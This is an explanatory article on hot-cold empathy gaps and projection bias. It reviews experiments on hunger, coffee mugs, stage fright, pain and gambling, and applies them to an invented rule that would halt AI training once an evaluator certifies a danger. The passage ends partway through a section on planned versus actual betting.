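# Hot-cold empathy gaps and affective forecasting errors in advance choices

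## What an advance choice assumes, and how the prediction can go wrong

A hot-cold empathy gap is an error in judging how much emotion changes what people want. Someone who is calm underestimates how much fear, pain, hunger or anger would alter their preferences and behaviour. Someone in such a state underestimates how differently they will see things once it passes. People make the same errors when they judge one another. Much of the research concerns everyday matters such as snacks, coffee mugs and cigarettes, but it bears on any advance choice, which is a decision made now about what should happen in a later situation. Examples include a patient writing down which treatments to refuse, a gambler setting a loss limit before the first bet, and an electorate passing an emergency law in a quiet year.

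In an invented example of such a law, voters approve a "standstill rule" for artificial intelligence (AI). If an official evaluator certifies that an AI system poses a danger specified in the rule, developers must stop training larger systems for 90 days. This is a conditional commitment, an advance choice that takes effect only if a specified event, the trigger, occurs.

Voters who settle in advance on a 90-day halt are predicting, whether they notice it or not, what they will want or at least put up with on the day it is triggered. When they vote, there is no certificate and nothing alarming in the news. They can picture the downsides of a halt fairly well, such as delayed products or idle engineers, but the danger only dimly. On the day of the trigger, they will learn that an official body has found the danger to be real. Some will be frightened and think 90 days absurdly short. Others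 may want to scrap the rule because a rival country is still training.

Anyone who wants the 90-day rule to survive the emergency needs some idea of what people will want during it, even though the rule is meant to hold whatever they feel. Legislators can repeal a rule that the public has come to hate, or replace one that looks weak with something much harsher overnight.

Three questions are at stake here, and they have separate answers:

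- Do preferences change under alarm?
- Do people foresee the change?
- If the calm and the alarmed judgment differ, whose preference should count?

The story of Ulysses and the Sirens shows why the accuracy of a prediction and the authority to act on it are separate questions. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. The song changed his preferences, but he had foreseen the change and chosen in advance to overrule his new preferences. Because he foresaw the change, his case involves no empathy gap, as *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) points out. Whether he was entitled to overrule his later preferences is a question about authority, which measuring his forecasting skill could not answer.

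### Cold states and hot states

A person is in a cold state when the emotion or drive in question is absent or weak, and in a hot state when fear, pain, craving, anger or another strong feeling is active. The labels apply only to the feeling being studied, so a person can be in a cold state for hunger and a hot state for anger at the same time.

Loewenstein (1996), an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its first full statement in *Out of Control*. He grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, emotions, physical pain and drug craving as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how desirable other things are. Fear, for example, is unpleasant and makes withdrawal more attractive. Loewenstein distinguished these factors from tastes, which change slowly and last. Visceral factors come and go with circumstances and leave a person's general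 dispositions unchanged.

He then put forward seven claims, which he called propositions to mark them as tentative. The fifth describes the empathy gap, in which people underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their own future behaviour. The sixth is that people also forget, as time passes, how strongly such factors influenced them in the past, so that what they did in a hot state comes to look puzzling. If that is right, a voter who has lived through one scare may have learned less about the next one than they should.

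Loewenstein argued that the effects of a hot state such as fear depend on its intensity, with people taking deliberate protective action at low levels and panicking or freezing only at higher ones. "Alarmed" can therefore describe a citizen who reads the evaluator's report with unusual care or one who can think of nothing else.

The gap runs in two directions. In the cold-to-hot gap, a calm person mispredicts what they will want or do in a hot state. Voters who approve the standstill rule in a quiet year run this risk. In the hot-to-cold gap, an aroused person mispredicts what they will want once calm, mistaking a passing preference for a stable one. Voters run that risk if they pass a permanent law in the week after a frightening incident. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, note that fewer studies have demonstrated the hot-to-cold gap. They suspect this is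 because researchers find the cold-to-hot gap more useful to study, since it is involved in addiction and other heat-of-the-moment problems.

Affective forecasting, or predicting one's own future feelings, is related to predicting one's choices but distinct from it. A voter may correctly predict that a certificate would frighten her and still be wrong about what she would then support. People also often overestimate how strong or lasting a future feeling will be (the impact bias) while underestimating how much it will affect their decisions.

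### The projection bias model

In 2003 three economists, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the pattern into a formula. Their reading of the evidence was that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change and underestimate how far. A prediction of future tastes then lies somewhere between the true future tastes and the present ones, and the simplest way to write this is as a weighted average:

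predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

In the paper's notation, a person's predicted utility is ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′). Utility, u, is how much good a thing does the person. The thing, c, can be a snack or an experience such as living with noise or on dialysis. The future state is s, the present state is s′, and α, which runs from 0 to 1, is the weight of the present state in the prediction. If α = 0, the person predicts their future utility correctly. If α = 1, they expect their future tastes to be the same as their present ones.

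The formula takes the change in tastes as given and describes only the error in predicting it. It also assumes that the person foresees the state. For example, a shopper who has just eaten knows she will be hungry by evening but underrates how much hunger will change her tastes. General self-knowledge doesn't help much either, since, as Loewenstein and colleagues note, someone can be well aware that they overshop on an empty stomach and still do it every time.

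In this model, a person makes a plan and later abandons it without having learned anything new. Under the standstill rule, however, a certificate gives voters new information. If a voter comes to favour a longer halt because the evaluator has found something worse than anyone had imagined when the rule passed, she is responding to evidence. Projection bias explains only the part of a change of mind that comes from being in a different state.

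The authors thought that virtually all the evidence they knew of on mispredicted tastes fitted the pattern, with noise as one possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they become more irritated by it, so they get even the direction of the change wrong.

### Working α from a snack study

The cleanest numbers come from the experiment that Read and van Leeuwen ran in Amsterdam. They approached employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university and offered each a free snack, to arrive in one week. The choice was between fruit (apples and bananas) and chocolate bars, crisps or nuts. Half of the people chose right after lunch, when they were sated, and half late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Within each half, some knew that the snack would come after lunch and some that it would come late in the afternoon. That made four groups, with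 50 people in each. The shares choosing an unhealthy snack were these:

| | Will be hungry in a week | Will be sated in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Sated now | 56% | 26% |

Future hunger clearly affected people's choices. Among those who were full when they chose, 56% picked the unhealthy snack for a hungry afternoon and only 26% picked it for the hour after lunch. But hunger at the time of choosing also affected the choice, although it was irrelevant to a snack a week away.

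To get α, treat the two groups whose present and future states match as showing true preferences, as Loewenstein and colleagues do. Hungry people want the unhealthy snack 78% of the time, then, and sated people 26%, a distance of 52 points. A sated person choosing for a hungry afternoon should arrive at 78% and arrives at 56%. Put into the formula:

56 = (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so α = 22/52, or about 0.42.

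In the other direction, a hungry person choosing for a sated hour should arrive at 26% and arrives at 42%:

42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, so α = 16/52, or about 0.31.

People covered somewhat more than half of the distance to their future tastes in one direction and about two-thirds of it in the other.

Applying the formula to group shares like this is only an illustration, because the model describes one person's utility, while the share of a group that picks a chocolate bar also depends on how tastes vary within the group. The difference between 0.42 and 0.31 also deserves little weight. It amounts to about three people in a group of 50, and Read and van Leeuwen found no statistical evidence that the two directions differed. The head-counts in one of their tables imply 54% and 44% for the two mixed groups, which would make the values 0.46 and 0.35.

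A harder problem with the benchmark is that people's choices changed on the day. When the researchers returned with the snacks a week later and let everyone choose again, most people wanted the unhealthy ones. From the paper's counts, the share was about 92% among people who had been hungry both times and 88% among those who had first chosen when sated and were now hungry. Even in the group that was sated both times, it was about 70%, up from 26% in their advance choices. If the choice on the day is the true preference, the advance choices of sated people for a hungry afternoon fell more than 30 points short of it, compared with 22 points in the first calculation.

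Read and van Leeuwen resisted that reading. People who are hungry when they choose for a hungry future already feel the hunger, so ignorance of it can't explain why they planned to eat more fruit than they ate. They are compared to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers feel the craving as they make the promise, but ask their future selves for restraint they won't practise now. On this account, the difference between 78% and 92% reflects an attempt at self-control, and only the gap between 56% and 78% is a failure of prediction. Comparing a calm vote with a poll from an alarming week raises the same difficulty, because a difference between them may be a mistake or may have been intended.

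A second estimate, based on prices, comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that mug owners asked $6.37 on average, while people without a mug offered $1.85. The experimenters then paid each side for accurately guessing the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. The formula gives an α of about 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. Both groups were predicting someone else's valuation, but in another mug study, described in a working-paper version of Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), students predicted their own selling price. One group expected to ask $3.73 but asked $5.40 once they had the mug.

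### The standstill rule in numbers

An α of 0.4 is thus a reasonable figure to play with, though nobody has measured it for fear of AI. Suppose that a voter, when calm, would bear a cost of $20 a month for the sake of a standstill, and that the same voter, when alarmed, would bear $100. These amounts are as invented as the rule. The calm voter, trying to predict what she will be willing to bear on the day of the certificate, arrives at

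0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $20 = $68.

She knows that she will care more, and she expects to be willing to pay more than three times what she would pay now, but her prediction is still $32 too low. Using the range of α from the snack and mug figures, her prediction would be about $75 if α were 0.31 and about $63 if it were 0.46.

Whether the shortfall affects her vote depends on what the halt costs her. Suppose she votes for the rule whenever she expects to find it worth the cost on the day. At $50 a month she votes yes, and at $120 she votes no, and in both cases she would still agree with her vote once alarmed. The error changes her vote only if the cost is between $68 and $100, when she rejects a rule that she would later have wanted.

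The error also runs in the other direction. An alarmed voter who predicts how much she will be willing to pay when calm gets 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $100 = $52, but the true figure is $20. She may vote for a permanent cost that she will resent by the following spring.

Loewenstein and colleagues model a shopper whose liking for a durable good, such as a tent, changes from day to day. Because of projection bias, he expects to feel as enthusiastic on every later day of ownership as he does today. If he has only one chance to buy, he is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. If he has many chances, and a purchase is harder to undo than to make, he will on average buy too much, since one day of high enthusiasm is enough. A legislature that can pass a law in any week but finds repeal difficult resembles that shopper. For purchases, their working paper suggested compulsory cooling-off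 periods before an irreversible decision.

All of this assumes that alarm makes people want the standstill more, but it might make them want it less. Suppose the certificate arrives in the same week as news that a foreign rival is training a larger system. The alarmed voter now fears falling behind, and she will bear only $5 a month for a halt. If she had foreseen this fear while calm, she would have predicted 0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $20 = $11, overstating her later support for the rule. If she had expected to fear the machine but came to fear the rival instead, she would have predicted $68 and wanted $5. No value of α produces that mistake, because $68 doesn't lie between $20 and $5. She misjudged which state she would be in, and the model applies only when she foresees that state correctly. Drafters therefore can't know in advance whether calm voters will overstate or understate their later support,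 so they can't correct for the empathy gap simply by making every rule stricter than those voters would like.

### Four ways emotion changes a choice

People who have been frightened many times are still poor at predicting what fright does. Van Boven and colleagues argue that this is because emotion affects choice in at least four overlapping ways, and people have little awareness of any of them.

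The prediction can also go wrong because strong feeling narrows attention. Frightening things capture and hold it, and any strong present feeling leaves less of it for past or future feelings. In Loewenstein's account, a hungry person makes short-sighted trades between food now and food tomorrow, but would probably trade money now against money later as anyone else would. Intense feeling also turns attention inwards, away from other people's interests. A calm voter thinking about a standstill considers prices, jobs and medical research as well as the danger, but on the day of the certificate she may stop thinking about much of that. She can list in advance what she would stop thinking about, but imagining not thinking about it is much harder, and perhaps impossible.

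Emotion also shrinks psychological distance, the sense of how far away something is. Events that arouse strong feelings seem nearer in time, and threatening objects seem nearer in space. A frightened reader could feel that a danger is coming next month when the evaluator places it several years away.

Mood also affects how people interpret information. They more readily recall information that matches their mood, read ambiguous material to fit it, and judge matching outcomes to be more likely. In one experiment that Van Boven and colleagues cite, people who listened to depressing music saw more sadness and rejection in other people's faces. Official findings about a new technology are usually hedged, so mood can easily affect how people read a sentence such as "the evaluator found no sign of this behaviour outside the laboratory".

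The last route is a direct impulse to act, which differs between emotions. Fear prepares people to escape their situation. Anger makes them surer of their conclusions and more inclined to act, usually against whoever made them angry, while sorrow makes them passive. The public could react to the same certificate with any of these emotions. People who fear the system would favour a halt, those angry at a foreign competitor could favour speeding up, and those who are mainly dispirited may not press for anything.

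How strongly people will feel on the day is also uncertain, because feelings depend more on vividness than on statistics. Loewenstein's examples include Audi, whose sales collapsed after well-publicised reports of sudden acceleration, although the cars were comparatively safe. A certificate written in bureaucratic prose might stir little feeling in most voters until there is a victim or film footage, but the standstill rule would come into force either way.

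These routes are hard to observe from the inside, even while they are operating. A frightened person experiences the danger as close and likely without noticing that fear makes it seem so, and therefore has little memory of the fear's effect to use in a later prediction. People also come up with their own reasons for preferences that have other causes. In repeated-exposure studies that Loewenstein cites, participants came to like things simply because the experimenters had shown them often, but readily attributed the liking to some feature of the thing itself. A voter who comes to support a harsher rule during a bad week will probably have reasons too, and some of them may be good.

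The people who write a rule like this have to predict other people's reactions as well as their own. Van Boven and colleagues argue that they first imagine how they themselves would react and then adjust for differences between themselves and others, so any empathy gap in the first step carries over into the second. In one of their studies, visitors to a campus gym read about three hikers lost without food or water. Before exercising, 57% thought the hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. Among visitors who had just exercised and were thirsty, 88% thought so. What the visitors expected to feel themselves statistically accounted for the difference.

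The carry-over can fail when people judge their political opponents. Van Boven and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which O'Brien and Ellsworth questioned people, either indoors or outside in a Michigan winter, about a politically active student lost on a winter hike. Those outside were more likely to say that the cold would trouble the student, but not when the student held political views opposed to their own. A frightened supporter of the standstill rule might likewise assume that her own party shares her fear but not consider whether the other party is frightened too.

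## Laboratory experiments on fear, pain and urgency

Hunger and the wish to keep a coffee mug are mild states compared with alarm. Researchers can't terrify people just to test their predictions, so they have studied weaker fear and pain, using stage fright, icy water and a clip from a horror film. Stage fright is a demanding test of the empathy gap because almost everyone has felt it, and many people squirm just imagining it. People should therefore predict its effects better than those of an emergency they have never been through.

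### Offers to perform in public

For *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) offered half of a lecture class of 174 students $5 to mime something, such as a stapler or a waterfall, in front of everyone else. The instructor would call up only some of the volunteers, so nobody would notice who had refused. The other half read the same offer as a hypothetical and predicted what they would do. Of these, 31% predicted that they would agree, but only 15% of the students with a real offer did. In a similar experiment with a class of 270, the task was to dance alone for a minute to the song "Super Freak". Again 31% predicted that they would agree, but only 8% of those with a real offer did. On average, students who imagined the offer said they would dance for about $21, while those who faced it wanted about $53.

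Some of this gap may be bravado, because people who accept an imaginary offer never have to follow through. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) asked 61 students whether they would tell their class a funny story in five days' time for $2. The choice looked binding, since everyone who said yes would have to go to the front. Five days later, just before the stories were due to begin, the researchers asked them all again. Of the 30 students who had first chosen in an ordinary mood, 10 had said yes. Six of those 10 now backed out, and no one switched from no to yes.

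The comparisons from the two papers look like this:

| Offer | Said yes in advance or in imagination | Said yes when it was real | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miming for $5 (2005) | 31% | 15% | 87 and 86, different people |
| Dancing for $5 (2005) | 31% | 8% | 129 and 132, different people |
| Dancing for $2 (2012) | 33% | 3% | 52 and 61, different people |
| Telling a funny story for $2 (2012) | 33% | 13% | the same 30 people |

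The first three rows compare different people, so they show an average error but not which people made it. Some students may even have underestimated their own courage. Averages are enough for a legislature estimating how much support a rule will keep, but a patient deciding whether to trust her own forecast needs evidence that follows individuals. Here, that evidence comes from 30 students, six of whom changed their minds.

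### Is emotion the cause?

To test whether emotion was one cause of the gap between imagined and real choices, Van Boven and colleagues altered people's mood before they made their predictions. The other 31 students in the funny-story experiment watched an 82-second clip from *The Shining* before choosing. Only 2 of them agreed to perform in five days' time, compared with 10 of the 30 who chose before seeing it. Although the clip had nothing to do with jokes or classmates, according to the researchers, the fear it caused gave the students a better idea of how anxious they would be when performing.

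The films also lowered students' predictions about dancing. Among students who had watched no film, 17 of 52 predicted that they would dance for $2, compared with 11 of 90 among those who had watched either the frightening clip or one chosen to make them angry. Only 2 of the 61 students with a real offer agreed, so the films made the predictions more accurate, but they were still too high. The researchers found no significant difference between fear and anger. They had thought there might be one because earlier work had linked anger to a greater readiness to take risks.

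To check whether a frightening film just makes people unwilling to do anything, the researchers asked another 82 students about two $5 jobs, dancing and transcribing interviews, which is tedious but not embarrassing. Of those who answered after the frightening clip, 12% said they would dance, compared with 28% of those who answered before seeing it. For transcribing, the figures were 45% and 50%. This fits the idea that fear makes people more alert to embarrassment in particular, although the difference in dancing fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

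In another experiment, the researchers tried to widen the empathy gap by asking 48 people at a university gym, either before or just after exercising, whether they would dance in front of an audience for $5. Half of those who hadn't yet exercised said yes, compared with 79% of those who had just finished. Exercise temporarily reduces anxiety and raises confidence, so the researchers interpreted the difference as a failure to anticipate the anxiety people would feel on the day. Nobody had to dance, so we can't tell how wrong either group was.

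The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause. In both dancing experiments, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between imagined and real choices less than once in a thousand times. Several of the results about mood only just pass the usual threshold of one in twenty. The researchers also never measured how frightened, angry or calm participants were, because asking people about their feelings can weaken the effect of those feelings on a decision. The claim that participants' moods changed therefore rests on earlier studies of the same films and of exercise.

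Five days after the film, when the students were due to tell their funny stories, 4 of the 30 who had first chosen before seeing it agreed to perform, and none of the 31 who had first chosen after seeing it did. Both groups had seen the film by then and differed only in when they first chose, so an answer given in a passing mood seems to have lasted beyond it. The difference is only four students, but voters who take a position on a halt to AI training while they are frightened might also keep it after the fear has passed.

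### Predicting other people's courage

In the 2005 experiments, students also predicted how many others would accept when the offer was real. Students who only imagined the offer to mime predicted that 43% would accept, and those who faced the offer themselves predicted 39%, but 15% accepted. In the dancing experiment, the corresponding predictions were 36% and 31%, and 8% accepted.

Students with a real offer expected others to be much braver, even though they themselves were sitting in the same room, facing the same prospect, and most of them had just refused. The same mistake is unsurprising among students with only an imaginary offer, since they were wrong about themselves too. Van Boven and colleagues attribute the error to a common belief that other people suffer less from embarrassment than oneself, which persists because people hide their embarrassment. If people hide fear in the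 same way, a frightened official could know exactly how frightened she is and still underestimate the public's fear.

The students who might have to dance also rated how much they had thought about being judged and how much about the $5. They thought only slightly more about the audience than the other students did, and that difference could easily be chance. The clearer difference was that they thought less about the money. This difference was also small and relies on self-reports, but it fits the idea that strong feeling narrows attention. A calm voter trying to imagine being alarmed may therefore make a mistake if she concentrates on the danger rather than on the prices and jobs she would think less about.

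### Pain and the definition of torture

Read and Loewenstein (1999) studied people's willingness to endure pain for money. According to Van Boven and colleagues' summary, people who were not in pain were more willing to expose themselves to future pain. Someone who agrees while calm to endure something unpleasant later may ask for too little money.

People make a similar mistake about pain they have already experienced. In an experiment by Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006), participants took a memory test while icy water caused them enough pain to impair their performance, and later explained their results. According to a 2013 review by Van Boven and colleagues, those who were no longer in pain underestimated how much it had impaired their performance, and only those who had gone back into the icy water judged its effect accurately. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, the researchers'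 paper, adds that participants couldn't correct for their current state even when told to.

In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) applied the empathy gap to public policy. Laws against torture generally define it by the severity of the pain, but the people who write and apply those laws are usually warm, rested and in company. Participants read about exposure to cold, sleep deprivation or solitary confinement as an interrogation technique, then judged how painful it was and whether it was ethical. Some did so while experiencing a mild form of the matching discomfort (cold, tiredness or social exclusion). For all three techniques, these participants were more likely to call the technique torture and to say that it should be forbidden. Van Boven and colleagues, whose 2013 review attributes the experiments to another team, conclude that policy makers will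 be too tolerant of harsh interrogation.

The difference between the two groups doesn't establish that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't show which group is wrong. People who are shivering might exaggerate how bad the cold cell is. The fourth and last experiment in *What Constitutes Torture?* addressed this and found that the comfortable people were wrong, because they underestimated the pain.

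Of all the laboratory work on empathy gaps, these experiments come closest to a vote on an emergency rule, because they measure what people think the authorities should be allowed to do. But a participant who feels cold is experiencing a mild form of what she is judging, which gives her relevant information about how much the technique hurts. A citizen who fears an AI system is not experiencing the harm it might do. Her fear could make her take a well-founded warning more seriously, but it would do the same for an unfounded one. The interrogation results therefore support the claim that comfortable people underrate suffering, but give much less support to the claim that frightened people are better judges of danger.

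Too much exposure to something can also make people calm about it. In an experiment described in the 2013 review, participants who copied out a mildly amusing joke five times found it less funny than those who copied it once, and they also thought other people would be less amused on first hearing it. Similar errors appeared with shocking images and annoying noises. An evaluator who reads reports of dangerous AI behaviour every week might likewise underestimate how strongly the public will react to its first such report. Even if she understands the system well, she would then predict poorly what people will want when a rule takes effect.

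### Expecting anger and feeling fear

In the dancing experiments, students knew which emotion was coming but misjudged its strength. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) found that people can also be wrong about which emotion they will feel. Women who imagined being harassed predicted that they would be angry and would confront the harasser, but those who were actually harassed mostly felt fear and did not confront him.

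The projection bias model doesn't cover mistakes about which emotional state a person will be in, such as expecting anger but feeling fear. A citizen who pictures herself demanding that a reckless company be shut down might find, when the news comes, that she mostly wants to stop reading about it. She would then fight less hard to keep a strict rule than her earlier vote for it suggested.

The result also suggests that statements such as "I would never put up with that" may be sincere and still be poor forecasts. Here, as in the dancing experiments, people imagined themselves as bolder than they or others turned out to be.

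### When a delayed gamble becomes immediate

Urgency can mean that the consequences of a choice are close, or that there is little time to make it. Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018) studied the first kind in *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking*. Earlier experiments found that people accept more risk when a lottery will be settled later than when it will be settled at once, presumably because they feel less anxious about a distant outcome. But those experiments compared different people or let people choose only once. Muda and colleagues tested whether the same people would switch to safer options as the outcome approached, much like someone who books a bungee jump and then refuses to jump.

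Researchers asked 137 people to choose between lotteries in 40 pairs, half of which offered a small chance of a large prize and half a large chance of a small one. Winnings could reach about $400. Four weeks later, just before the draw, the participants returned and could change their choices. The average number of riskier choices rose from 10.2 out of 20 to 11.2, although the researchers had expected participants to become more cautious.

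Familiarity with the lotteries probably doesn't explain why people took more risk in the second round. When 85 other people made both rounds of choices in a single visit, with no delay before the draw, their average barely moved, from 10.6 to 10.8.

Emotion doesn't explain the extra risk-taking very well either. Participants reported more negative feelings on the second visit, and their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, went up. But people who were more prone to negative feelings didn't change their choices more than others. In an unplanned analysis, nearly all of the extra risk-taking came from men, whose arousal stayed the same. Women's arousal rose, but their choices hardly changed. Muda and colleagues suggest that strong feelings may distort how people weigh very small and very large chances, or that people in a bad mood gamble in the hope of cheering themselves up. They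 find the second explanation less plausible because it fits their data poorly.

Specialists in risky choice predicted the wrong direction, which is awkward for someone drafting an emergency rule. Their experiment tests whether preferences change, the first of the three questions about advance choices, and finds that they change modestly. It doesn't measure an empathy gap, because nobody asked the participants to predict their later choices. If a voter assumes that everyone becomes cautious when danger is near, the experiment contradicts that assumption. Van Boven and colleagues also note that people gamble more freely with hypothetical money than with real money, so bringing a risk closer may not have the same effect as making it real.

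Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, asked people to predict other people's choices rather than their own. In their experiment, 69 students chose 90 times between a gamble and a sure amount that was worth the same on average, and another 69 students predicted those choices. When there was a small chance of winning, people gambled 58% of the time, while the predictors expected 47%. When a loss was likely, people gambled 66% of the time to avoid it, while the predictors expected 58%. When a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, most people chose the sure amount, but the predictors expected more gambling. In all four situations, the predictions were closer to an even split than the choices were.

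Sun and colleagues also asked how elated or disappointed the person choosing would feel. The predictors named the right feelings but expected them to be weaker than the choosers did. In the statistical analysis, this underestimate of intensity accounted for most of the error, rather than misjudgment of how a given feeling would affect a choice. This result is hard to reconcile with the common finding that people overestimate the strength of future feelings and underestimate their influence on decisions. The difference may be partly because those findings concern people's own feelings, while Sun and colleagues asked about someone else's. Both groups also sat at computers in a laboratory and rated anticipated feelings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a calm person predicts a frightened one.

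Neither team asked people to predict what they would choose under time pressure, so their findings about stage fright and a four-week delay don't show how well people foresee the effects of hurry. A minister with an hour to decide whether to suspend a rule may have less information, fewer advisers and no time for second thoughts, whether or not she is frightened.

### Equal errors in both directions

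Most of these experiments test how people in a calm state judge an aroused one. The cleanest comparison of that direction with the reverse uses hunger. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, Fisher and Rangel had people bid money for snacks, and varied how hungry they were both when they bid and when they would eat. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

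In the projection bias model, each error equals α times the gap between the snack's value to a hungry person and its value to a full one. That gap is the same in both directions, so errors of 20 and 19 cents imply almost the same α. The two errors also seemed to arise in the same way. Hunger changed how people valued features such as taste, but not more cerebral ones such as healthiness.

The symmetry between errors made when hungry and when full, seen in the experiment with snacks, may not hold for fear. People get hungry several times a day and have had thousands of chances to compare the two states, but few have felt real alarm about a technology even once. If the symmetry did hold for fear, a law that legislators passed in a panic would differ from what people later wanted by about as much as one they passed in complacency.

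### Real and imagined disgust

The dancing experiments treat an imagined choice as a calm one and a real choice as an emotional one. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, tested whether brain activity supports this assumption. They showed 27 people in a scanner pictures of 50 unpleasant foods, such as pigs' feet and canned oysters, and asked how much they would pay, from nothing to $4, to avoid eating each one. The bids were imaginary in the first round and real in the second. The computer picked one food and a random price. Participants who had bid at least that price paid it and avoided the food, while the others had to eat two or three spoonfuls.

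People usually claim in surveys that they would pay more for something than they really do. Kang and Camerer therefore had two competing expectations about how much people would bid to avoid eating disgusting food. They assumed that disgust raises the bid and the pain of paying lowers it, and people are likely to underrate both when they only imagine the choice. Imagined bids will be too low if people underrate the disgust more than the pain of paying, and too high if the reverse is true. The real bids were higher than the imagined ones, so disgust seems to have been harder to imagine. Real choices also produced distinct activity in the insula and the amygdala, regions that neuroscientists associate with disgust and fear.

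This is some evidence that a real prospect engages emotion in a way that an imagined one doesn't, but everyone completed the two rounds in the same order. Participants were seeing every food for the second time when the bids became real, and having already pictured eating it might have been enough to raise their bids. Muda and colleagues ran a separate experiment to address this problem in their own study. The direction of causation in the scan results is also unclear. Kang and Camerer point out that strong disgust could lead to high bids, but low bids could also lead to strong disgust, because someone who bids little can expect to have to eat the food.

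Their reasoning about two opposing errors also applies beyond food. A calm voter may underrate both how much the danger will frighten her and how much it will hurt to lose money or a job to a halt in AI development. Whether she later wants the halt more or less than she predicted depends on which error is larger. In moral choices, the second error seems to be larger at least some of the time. Kang and Camerer cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people said they would give up more money to spare others mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Support for a costly rule that mainly protects strangers could shrink in the same way once people have to pay for it.

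### Repeated and contrary results

People overestimated their willingness to perform in all four comparisons between imagined or advance choices and real ones. But the same three researchers worked on all four, and Loewenstein also co-wrote the interrogation paper and the study of enduring pain for money. Much of the work predates the mid-2010s, when many psychologists began registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. A registered replication of the funny-story experiment by an independent team, with several hundred people instead of 30, would be more useful than another small study with a new kind of embarrassment.

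An older study, Sherman (1980), found the opposite error. People underestimated their willingness to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues argue that singing to a stranger by phone is less embarrassing than facing classmates, and that Sherman's participants were doing researchers a favour, while their own participants were considering an offer of payment. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known. They also suggest that people's predictions about an emergency could be wrong in either direction, depending on who asks for the sacrifice and how. A government that appeals for help after an alarming discovery might get more cooperation than people had predicted when they were calm.

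Addiction involves much stronger feelings than stage fright. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which heroin addicts valued an extra maintenance dose they would receive five days later. Those who had just had their regular dose, and so were not craving, valued the extra dose less than those still waiting for theirs. In another study, smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how impatient they would later be to smoke. The gap appeared in both studies even though the participants had plenty of experience of craving.

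The effects of strong fear can't be predicted simply by scaling up those of weak fear, because in Loewenstein's account strong fear can make people panic or freeze. A student who declines to dance for $2 is taking a deliberate precaution, but someone who believes her family is in danger might act quite differently. The size of students' prediction errors in a lecture hall is a poor guide to how well she would have predicted her own behavior.

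## Planned and actual choices after losses

People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Many refuse to bet on a coin toss unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. The standstill rule would impose losses from its first day, so anyone predicting whether voters will keep it needs to know whether people foresee how a loss will change their choices.

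### Guessing the price of a mug

The mug experiments are relevant here because an owner who sells a mug loses it. In such experiments, including those of Kahneman et al. (1990), researchers give goods to a randomly chosen half of the participants, so owners and buyers should like the goods equally on average. Yet in the coffee mug experiment described earlier, owners asked for more than three times what buyers offered, and each side's guess at the other's price was about $2 too close to its own. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) documented this error among both owners and buyers in two studies.

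The owners might have guessed too high even without a mug of their own, since Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, found that people generally overestimate what others will pay for goods. But this tendency doesn't explain why buyers guessed too low, or why people misjudge their own future prices. In both experiments in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes* (Loewenstein and Adler, 1995), people without an object underestimated how much they would value it after receiving it.

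Whether these mistakes are about loss is less certain. Simmons (2015), in *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect*, questions whether loss aversion causes the gap between owners' and buyers' prices. People mispredict the prices whatever the cause, but gambling experiments test for mispredictions about loss more directly because participants actually lose money.

### Betting more than planned

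*Planned versus actual betting in sequential gambles* (Andrade and Iyer, 2009) compares the bets people planned with the bets they made. An earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Inconsistencies in Gambling and the Role of Feelings* (2007), describes three experiments with students who had come expecting about $15 for taking part. The researchers told them they could bet up to $5 of this money on each of two gambles. Each gamble usually gave them an even chance of doubling the bet or losing it.

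Before playing, the students chose their first bet and two possible second bets, one in case they won the first gamble and one in case they lost it. They believed these choices were final. About a minute later, just before each bet was due, the researchers reminded them of the bet they had planned and unexpectedly let them change it.

In the first experiment, students planned to bet $2.44 on the second gamble if they had won and $1.87 if they had lost. They expected a loss to make them more careful, but it didn't. The table shows what the eventual losers and winners had planned for the second gamble, and what they then bet:

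| | Losers: planned | Losers: bet | Winners: planned | Winners: bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | $1.93 | $2.59 | $2.32 | $2.36 |
| Experiment 2 | $1.93 | $2.33 | $2.28 | $2.15 |
| Experiment 2, told to set feelings aside | $1.88 | $1.99 | $2.57 | $2.62 |
| Experiment 3 | $2.28 | $2.99 | $2.33 | $2.32 |

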